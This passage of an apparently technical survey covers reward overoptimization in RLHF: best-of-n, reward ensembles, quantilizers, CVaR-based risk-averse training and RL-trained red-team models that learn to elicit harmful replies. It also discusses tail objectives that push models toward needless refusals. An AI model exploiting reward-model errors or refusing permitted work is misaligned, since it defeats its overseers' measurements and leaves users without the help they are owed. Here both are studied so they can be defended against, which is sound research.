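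They attribute the loss from b mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. If developers use them to retrain the reward model k times at equal distances along the way, the formula predicts a gold score higher by b·d·log k, assuming a and b stay the same.

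Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, but it reached a higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for the other. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

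The gold model is also only a stand-in for human labelers, so this experiment leaves out the additional error they introduce when they choose an answer that merely looks good.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

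$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing a KL divergence much above log(pM) therefore brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40% if p is 1.

The experiments were consistent with this slow growth. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best n for each, up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root.

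### How large should n be?

The best n depends on how accurate the reward model is and on how often the starting policy gives good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out this relationship for a single prompt. They measure the reward model by ε², its average squared error on answers from the starting policy. To measure the starting policy, they compare it with some better policy π* and define coverage as

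$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

If π* always gives one particular answer, and the starting policy gives that answer 10% of the time, C is 10. A lower C means better coverage.

With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-n falls short of π* by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as it was. If the answers that become more common are the ones with the largest errors, the average squared error among the chosen answers can be as high as nε².

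Suppose C is 10 and the reward model's typical error ε is 0.01. At n = 100, both terms are 0.1. At n = 10,000, the second term alone is 1, the full range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows like √(nε²), so a better proof couldn't remove this term. But these are worst cases, and a reward model whose errors are spread evenly over good and bad answers will do much better.

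Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. It aims to sample each answer with probability

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\cdot\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\tau}\right\}$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward, τ sets the degree of caution, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software estimates λ from n sampled answers. It then goes through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one accepted. Above the threshold, an answer's probability grows in a straight line with its score, whereas in ideal RLHF it grows exponentially. An overrated answer therefore gains much less.

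With the right τ, the guaranteed loss is of order √(Cε²), or about 0.03 in the example, compared with about 0.1 for best-of-n at its best n. No method can guarantee a loss smaller than this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee still holds as n grows, so extra computation does no harm.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods at n = 8,192. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on school math problems, relative to one random answer from the small open model Phi-3-Mini.

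| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking the first one. Best-of-n did as well as the pessimistic method with the two largest reward models. The comparison favors the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose the best value of τ for it but fixed n for best-of-n.

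### Expected reward or win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, March 2026) is a reply that reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. Block is an author of both papers. Sriraman and Block object that when the only data are comparisons, nobody observes a numerical true reward, so its average is an artificial target. They instead judge a method by its win rate against the starting policy, and measure the reward model's error by the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it ranks in the wrong order.

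By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is, up to a logarithmic factor, as good as any method that samples from the starting policy and scores the answers. The pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues can do far worse. In both papers, best-of-n gets worse when n is too large.

The two verdicts differ because an average depends on how severe each error is, while a comparison counts only as a win, a loss or a tie. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers with large errors in their reward, which can change an average a great deal. Policy A beats policy B in 99.9% of comparisons, and would still do so if its disasters scored −1,000,000 instead of −100.

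Win rate is a sensible way to compare chatbots on style or helpfulness, where no single answer matters much, but it is a poor basis for a safety claim because it gives a catastrophic answer the same weight as a slightly clumsy one. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small error rate in ranking pairs puts no general limit on the loss in expected reward.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers hope that a KL penalty will keep reward errors from doing much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed. They show that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

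The proof shifts a tiny amount of probability onto answers with enormous scores. Take the errors from the earlier table, which exceed w with probability 1/w³. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Suppose a new policy gives such answers once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves like the old one. Its average proxy reward rises by more than 100, but its KL divergence is only about

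$$10^{-4}\left(\log\frac{10^{-4}}{10^{-18}}-1\right)\approx 0.003$$

nats. For comparison, choosing the better of two answers has a KL divergence of 0.19. If the policy instead gives answers with errors above a billion once in a million times, the average rises by more than 1,000 and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00005. In both cases, nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes.

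With normal errors, a small KL divergence can't raise the average proxy reward by much. If the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of K can raise its average by at most √(2K), which is about 0.08 for a K of 0.003. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

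The negative theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but other policies may score just as well, and training might find one of those. A language model also has a finite number of possible answers, so its rewards can only approximate a heavy tail. The positive theorem assumes independence, which probably doesn't hold for real reward models. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are normally distributed but occur only on mediocre answers. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, so stronger selection eventually stops finding better ones.

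They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal. Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an adversarial search to build high-scoring texts. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With a heavy tail, a policy could gain much more reward at a much smaller divergence.

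So heavy tails probably don't explain the declines Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on quality. But their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a 2024 test of two small reward models is weak evidence about the rewards developers use now. Some rewards are heavy-tailed, such as the profit of an agent that trades stocks, because financial returns are heavy-tailed.

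Clipping rewards removes the heavy tail but also hides how bad the worst outcomes are. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to consider huge losses. Capping only the high scores should avoid most of this problem, because it limits the errors that a maximizer selects for and leaves large penalties in place. The agent would then ignore unusually large gains, however.

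### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\qquad\quad \min_i R_i\qquad\quad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i(R_i)$$

The average reduces a single model's mistake without removing it. If one of five models overrates an answer by 20 points, the average is still 4 points too high. The minimum removes the mistake if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. The third rule subtracts a penalty when the models disagree.

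The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. In one version, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people. With these labels, optimizing the ensemble's average reward under best-of-n still led to overoptimization, but optimizing the minimum or penalizing disagreement didn't. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models with noise, and 30% higher without it.

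In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum across several reward models or penalizing their disagreement reduced overoptimization, and either method prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

One drawback is the extra computation, since every answer needs five scores. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation by giving one network three separate output layers, and this version reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. Taking the minimum can also be too cautious. If four models score an unusual answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at −1, the answer gets −1, even if the four are right.

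Averaging reward models helps less when they share errors. Coste and colleagues' five models had the same pretrained network and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In the normal example with equal variances, averaging five models with independent errors would raise the true quality of the best of 100 answers from 1.77 to 2.29. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models would raise it only to 1.98, and even infinitely many models would raise it only to 2.05.

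*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. Its argument relies on the combined reward being close to the true one, but averaging doesn't remove an error that every model shares. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that earlier tests found such shared errors even among models with different pretraining. It also describes a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving that found disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, which is a problem for any rule that treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

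Using different model families didn't solve the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). Four models, including the one in training, judged answers to math problems, and the reward was the average of their judgments. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. This test provides little evidence about the minimum, which would have been harder to exploit unless all four models made the same mistake.

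As with MaxMin-RLHF, this minimum isn't taken over answers, so even an ensemble that scores every answer correctly would rank policy A above policy B.

### Quantilizers

Another remedy is to stop choosing the top-scoring option. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with the same relative probabilities as in the base distribution.

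This rule makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. If c(a) is the harm from action a, which may be unknown but can't be negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(a)]$$

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the result as a limit on harm: choosing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. In the normal example, a random answer from the top 1% has an expected true quality of 1.88, slightly more than the 1.77 for the best of 100, although both methods can make an answer up to 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

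Sriraman and Block arrived at the same rule while looking for a version of best-of-n that doesn't get worse as n grows. Their method chooses at random from the top 1/M of answers by proxy reward. For example, the software might sample 1,000 answers and return a random one of the top 50. Sampling more answers locates the top 5% more precisely without making the choice more extreme. Developers still have to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method wherever a decline at large n is acceptable.

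In the earlier example, an overrated flaw occurs in one answer in 1,000. Best-of-10,000 almost always returns a flawed answer, while a quantilizer with q = 1% does so 10% of the time, however many answers it samples. That is still 100 times the original rate, so the guarantee is useful only if harm is very rare in the base distribution. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect this when the base distribution comes from a human teacher. The teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but probably not the mistakes they often make themselves.

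A quantilizer also loses performance, because it passes over the best action even when the scores are right. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the limit on harm too. If a disaster requires a particular sequence of ten actions, and the quantilizer picks each action from the top 10%, the sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution.

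## Can training target the worst few percent of answers?

If an average gives rare disasters too little weight, developers can keep the RLHF setup and replace the average with CVaR, the average score within the worst share α of cases. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big] $$

where Y is a random answer from the policy π and G is its reward minus its share of the usual KL penalty, which is β times the logarithm of π(Y|x)/π_ref(Y|x). At α = 1 this is ordinary RLHF. At α = 1%, leaving out the penalty, it ranks policy B above policy A. But the objective still averages over prompts, so a rare prompt that always draws a harmful answer has little effect on it.

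### Learning the threshold

To calculate CVaR, the software has to know which answers belong to the tail, and the boundary moves whenever the policy changes. In 2000 the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that finds the boundary and the average together:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here η is a trial threshold, and (η − Z)₊ is the amount by which a score Z falls below it, or zero if the score is higher. For policy A at α = 1%, a threshold of 1 gives 1 − 100 × 0.001 × 101 = −9.1. A threshold of 0 gives −10, and a threshold of 2 gives −108.1. The best threshold is 1, so the CVaR is −9.1. A wrong threshold can only make the result too low, so training can adjust both the threshold and the policy to increase the result.

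In each training step, Liu and colleagues draw eight prompts, pick a risk level α for each and sample 32 answers per prompt. A small network predicts the threshold. Suppose α is 10% and the prediction is 2. If four of the 32 answers score below 2, the tail holds 12.5% of them, which is too many, so the update lowers the threshold. If only three do, the update raises it. Each answer then gets a credit of

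$$u=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta-G)_+$$

and the policy shifts toward answers with more credit. An answer that scores 5 gets a credit of 2, and so does one that scores 50. An answer that scores 1.5 gets 2 − 10 × 0.5 = −3. Adding the same amount to every credit doesn't change the average gradient, so the update depends only on the answers below the threshold. (A correction for the KL penalty also applies only to those answers.)

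### Training on the lowest-scoring answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) had earlier applied CVaR to RLHF more simply. Its method samples one answer to each prompt in a batch, ranks all the answers together by score and trains only on the lowest-scoring share. This share starts as the full batch and gradually shrinks to α. Because answers to different prompts are ranked together, much of the tail comes from hard prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues look for the worst answers to each prompt.

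Tests of the method used two older models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The models had to continue film reviews in a positive tone or internet text without toxicity. The table shows average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts.

| Task and model | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
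| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between training runs. The film-review gain for GPT-2 is less certain, and the GPT-J comparison uses one run of each method. All four figures are averages over hard prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst answers to a given prompt still were. The tail was also broad, with α between 20% and 40% in the film-review settings that the paper compares.

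Risk-averse training also beat RLHF on the average over all prompts, surprisingly, since RLHF optimizes that average. Part of the gain may come from moving further from the starting model. That would fit with the slight rise from 44.3 to 47.4 in GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

### One model for many risk levels

With this method, developers have to fix α before training and train a new model for each value of α. Liu and colleagues instead give α to the model as an input. Their model has five small sets of extra parameters in its attention layers, and a small network determines how to mix them based on α. For Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters, this adds about 1% to the parameter count. They trained at risk levels of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested at the levels in between.

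One test used prompts that might draw harmful answers, and the reward was the negative of a harm score. The table shows Pythia-70M's average reward among the worst 20% and the worst 80% of its 64 answers to each prompt. The fixed-level models were trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with α described in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
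| Trained at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Mixing the outputs of two trained models | 7.20 | 8.54 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training at 10% scored about 3 points higher on the worst fifth of answers than training at 90%, which is close to ordinary RLHF, and it scored no lower on the broader average. The single risk-conditioned model nearly matched the separately trained ones. As a check, Google's Gemma 4 also judged the answers for safety, and at the 20% level it chose the separately trained model's answers 56.4% of the time.

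The published figures should be treated with caution, however. Liu and colleagues repeated the harm test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the models trained at fixed levels, all 20 scores are exactly 0.05 higher for the larger Pythia than for the small one, and 0.11 or 0.12 higher for Llama. Separately trained models would almost never differ so evenly, so the larger models add little independent evidence.

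Some of the film-review figures also can't all come from a single policy. The model trained at 90% is listed as averaging 0.49 over its worst 40% of answers and 0.69 over its worst 60%. The answers in between would have to average 1.09, but the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. These problems don't affect the mathematics of the method, but they make the tables weak evidence of how much the method helps.

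### Comparing whole distributions

CVaR does not distinguish between answers outside the tail. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method from Chittepu and colleagues, instead compares the whole distribution of a policy's harm scores with that of a reference policy, the model before reinforcement learning.

Write Q(q) for the cost at quantile q, so that Q(0.99) is the cost that 1% of answers exceed. The new policy is safer by first-order stochastic dominance if

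$$Q_{\text{new}}(q)\le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)\quad\text{for every } q$$

This means that the new policy exceeds any given cost limit no more often than the reference does. If policy B is the reference and cost is the negative of the score, policy A fails this test. Its cost is lower than B's at most quantiles (−1 against −0.8), but it is 100 in the worst 0.1% of cases.

Many pairs of policies are like A and B, with neither dominating the other. RAD therefore replaces the strict test with a total, and requires

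$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

where κ is the required improvement and the weights w(q) determine which quantiles matter most. The same weights define a spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the costs:

$$\rho_w=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq$$

Equal weights give the mean, while CVaR spreads all the weight evenly over the worst share of cases. Weights that rise smoothly, such as 2q or 3q², fall between the two because they count every answer but count the worst ones most. The mean favors policy A over policy B. With weights of 2q, the two nearly tie, at 0.798 for A and 0.8 for B when converted back to scores. With 3q², B leads by 0.8 to 0.70.

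To train on this total, Chittepu and colleagues treat it as an optimal transport problem, which means finding the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another. The best plan pairs the two policies' costs by rank, lowest with lowest, second lowest with second lowest, and so on. These pairings change abruptly when two answers swap ranks, which makes the gradient unreliable. The researchers therefore let each cost have several partners and use Sinkhorn iteration, which repeatedly rescales the pairing table until its rows and columns add up correctly. Because the result changes smoothly, they can calculate how much a small shift in each quantile would help, and the policy update rewards answers whose costs are below those quantiles.

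Chittepu and colleagues use an approximation that probably weakens the effect on the tail. The exact formula for a quantile's gradient divides by the density of answers near that quantile, but they drop this factor because they don't know its value. Since answers are sparse in the tail, the exact formula would give the tail quantiles more influence.

More seriously, the requirement counts only improvements. With CVaR weights on the worst 1%, replacing policy B with policy A produces improvements totaling 0.18 and deteriorations totaling 10.08. A would pass with κ = 0.1, even though its CVaR is 9.9 worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, but say these typically approach zero by the end of training. That may be true in practice, but the constraint doesn't ensure it.

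They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, against Safe RLHF, which limits only the average cost. The table shows the share of safe answers on test prompts, according to the cost model used in training. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini rated each version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests.

| Method | Safe answers (%) | HarmBench win / tie / loss (%) |
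|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 |
| RAD, one quantile only | 88 | 39.6 / 28.6 / 31.8 |
| RAD, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97 | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 |
| RAD, linear weights (2q) | 94 | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 |
| RAD, power weights (3q²) | 96 | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96 | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 |

CVaR weights reduced the share of unsafe answers from 7% to 3%. Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gain seems to come from emphasizing the tail rather than from comparing distributions as such. The single-quantile version did worst, and its results varied by about 10 points between runs.

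The reward model rated answers from the CVaR, linear and single-quantile versions as less helpful than Safe RLHF's more often than not. The CVaR version also had a higher average harm cost than Safe RLHF, although its harm cost in the worst 10% was lower. The versions with power and exponential weights kept most of the safety gain and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF, so they look like the better choice on this evidence.

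### How many samples a tail needs

Neither RAD nor risk-conditioned training targeted anything narrower than the worst 10% of answers. Targeting a smaller share takes a lot of compute because training learns only from the answers it samples. In Liu and colleagues' setup, each step uses 256 answers. With policy A, a disaster appears in about 23% of steps. In the other 77%, the worst sampled answers are ordinary, so the update does nothing about disasters. CVaR at 10% gives a disaster ten times the weight when one appears, but it doesn't make one appear more often. A failure with a probability of one in a million would appear only two or three times in the whole run of 10,000 steps.

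At a risk level of 1%, a step with eight prompts and 32 answers per prompt would have only two or three tail answers in total, and nearly three quarters of the prompts would have no answer from their true worst 1%. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the squared error of the threshold's gradient that grows with 1/α², so the limit is a hundred times higher at 1% than at 10%. This limit is pessimistic, because the variance from sampling answers grows only about elevenfold when the threshold is about right. Developers would still need roughly ten times as many samples to compensate.

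This problem predates the method's use in language models. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that the standard method discards all but a share α of the samples, and that learning only from the worst outcomes can be very slow. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an extreme form of the problem, which it calls "blindness to success". Suppose a model fails 70% of its coding tasks and every failure scores 0. At α = 10%, every score in the tail is 0 and so is the threshold, so no answer scores below it and the gradient vanishes. The successful 30% of attempts have no effect on training. The chance of avoiding this falls exponentially as the gap between the failure rate and α widens. The danger is greatest with pass/fail grades, because reward models rarely give exact ties.

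Chaudhary and colleagues' gradual schedule is meant to avoid this trap by letting the model learn from successes before training narrows to the tail. *Return Capping* (2025) warns that the policy may then get stuck at the solution with the best average, if that solution is very different from the one with the best tail. The paper proposes instead keeping every sample and lowering any score above a cap to the cap. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes another remedy, sampling high-risk situations more often. For a chatbot, this would mean searching for dangerous prompts instead of waiting for them to come up.

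### Errors in the lowest scores

Selecting for low scores also selects for errors, because it favors answers that the reward model underrates. In the earlier example with normal errors and equal variances, the worst 1% of answers by score are on average 3.77 points below the mean in score but only 1.88 below it in true quality, which still makes them bad answers. With heavy-tailed errors, most of the lowest scores belong to ordinary answers, and training on them does little for safety.

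Harmful answers that the reward model overrates are a bigger danger because they never enter the tail. If the reward model gave policy A's disasters a score of 1, A's CVaR would be a perfect 1 at every risk level.

Like a cap on high scores, tail training gives no extra credit above the threshold, so it is less likely than RLHF to push the policy toward answers with hugely inflated scores. The protection is partial because the threshold rises as the policy improves.

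Liu and colleagues accept that their reward models are imperfect and that training could exploit them. Gemma 4's judgments partly address this concern, as GPT-4o-mini's do for RAD. Liu and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, in which people would score several answers to each prompt and evaluators would average the lowest scores.

### Caution and refusals

Tail objectives favor answers with predictable scores, such as refusals. Suppose a helpful answer scores 1 in 95% of cases and −5 in the other 5%, while a refusal always scores 0.3. Helping has the higher mean, 0.7, but it averages −2 in the worst 10% of cases, so refusing scores better under CVaR at that level. Refusing is the right choice if the −5 represents serious injury, but not if it represents a factual slip that the user would notice.

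Liu and colleagues' harm test can't detect needless refusals, because the reward measured only harm and a model that refused everything could score well. To address excessive caution, they make α adjustable, with higher values for casual conversation or creative writing. They concede that there is no accepted procedure for choosing α. They also warn that someone could raise it to make a model less careful, and recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict its range and log each choice.

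Chittepu and colleagues measured helpfulness separately, so their results show how much of it was lost to caution. They argue that some loss may be desirable in medical or legal uses. But withholding useful medical advice can injure a patient, and training on the worst answers accounts for that injury only if the score counts it as harm.

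## Does automated red-teaming find the worst case, and does training on its finds remove it?

Training on the worst few percent of answers can correct only failures that appear during sampling. Automated red-teaming searches for more, and adversarial training then trains the model on the failures found. Together they are meant to improve the worst case, although each usually optimizes an average.

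### The min-max objective

Recall that the elicitation probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer to prompt x is harmful. The ideal policy π solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{x\in X}\ p_\pi(x)$$

where X is the set of prompts that anyone might send. For each policy, the maximum finds the prompt most likely to produce a harmful answer. The minimum then picks the policy for which this highest probability is lowest. A policy that refuses everything would win, so developers also have to require good average performance on ordinary work.

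The worst prompt can change whenever the policy does. Suppose one prompt produces a harmful answer 90% of the time and another 80%. Fixing the first lowers the maximum only to 80%, and the second becomes the worst. An exact solution would therefore require searching all of X after every training step. X contains every text that fits into the model's input, which is too many to search, so practical systems instead use a red-team model that learns to write prompts likely to produce harmful answers.

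### What a red-team model maximizes

At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, while a classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. Write q for the red-team model's distribution over questions, q₀ for that distribution before reinforcement learning, and h for the classifier's harm score. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

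$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[h(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The red-team model's training objective is the RLHF objective with harm as the reward. It is an average over the questions the model writes, not a maximum over all possible questions.

Without the KL penalty, maximizing the average and finding the maximum have the same solution in theory. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the best q always asks the single worst question. But a developer who wants to fix the chatbot needs more than one question. Once a red-team model has found a question that always works, this objective doesn't reward it for finding many others that work just as well.

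Before any training, the red-team model wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, more than 40% of its questions drew one. However, 78% of the questions contained the same word. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers.

The formula for ideal RLHF helps explain why the penalty matters. Two attacks that work equally often keep their original relative frequencies, so an ideal red-team model wouldn't discard either. But a weak penalty magnifies small differences. With β = 0.005, if one attack works 90% of the time and another works 85% of the time, the ratio of the first's frequency to the second's grows by a factor of about 22,000. Real training magnifies differences further, because it reinforces the attacks that happen to succeed early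 and then samples them more often.

### Rewards for variety

A natural remedy is to reward the red-team model for variety as well as success. When Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) removed the diversity term from their reward in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, the prompt generator collapsed to a very narrow set of prompts.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, maximize

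$$\mathbb{E}\Big[h(x,y)-\lambda_E\log q(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)$$

The term with log q(x) is an entropy bonus, which rewards the red-team model for being unpredictable. This bonus alone doesn't prevent repetition, because the model could keep drawing at random from the same thousand prompts. The novelty rewards Bᵢ compare each prompt with all the earlier ones, by wording and by meaning, so they fall when the model repeats itself. The optimum therefore changes as the list of past prompts grows, and the model can earn more total reward with a newer prompt even if it is somewhat less successful.

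Hong and colleagues tested this on Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had produced no toxic answers on a standard fixed set of prompts. Their red-team model, with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts whose answers a classifier rated as toxic. A fixed test can therefore miss a lot, but the count of 196 may be inflated. In one of the four examples in the paper's main text, Llama tells the user that becoming a doctor isn't realistic because the user is a language model, and the classifier gives this answer a 94% probability of being toxic. The answers in the other three examples are also confused rather than abusive. A search for high harm scores also selects for the classifier's mistakes, just as best-of-n selects for a reward model's mistakes.

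*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits the problem into two steps. A language model first writes many different attack goals, each with its own test of success. The red-team model then makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward for a new attempt is higher if the style differs from that of the most similar earlier attempt. The reward multiplies success, variety and the other terms, so a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another. The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, where a higher diversity score means more varied attacks.

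| Method | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 89% |
| Separate goals and a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 79% |

The full method found far more varied attacks than the success-only reward, but its success rate was 17 percentage points lower. These success rates were measured with a general moderation filter. On the tests written for each specific goal, the full method succeeded only 3% of the time, because the red-team model had mostly learned to trigger the filter regardless of the goal. Results also varied a lot between runs, especially for the curiosity rewards.

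*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) changes the objective more fundamentally by using a GFlowNet, a training method that aims to sample each prompt in proportion to its reward instead of concentrating on the highest. If a thousand prompts earn the same reward, each should be sampled equally often. Successes against safety-trained targets were too rare for this to work well alone, so the researchers added a second stage that trains on the successful prompts already collected. With that stage, the method balanced variety and success better than novelty rewards did.

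More recent results suggest that a variety reward is itself a proxy. *PIPETTE* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, found that red-team models can earn such rewards by rewording a few strategies, and that their estimated coverage of unseen attacks stops growing during training. It therefore keeps a list of strategies that have worked and rewards successful attacks that the list doesn't cover. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a variety reward slightly lowered success on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on other kinds. With some settings, however, training collapsed, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

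### A lower bound on the worst case

However varied the attacks are, a search can try only some set S of the possible prompts, and

$$\max_{x\in S}p(x)\ \le\ \max_{x\in X}p(x)$$

The worst prompt a search finds gives only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave, so a search can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

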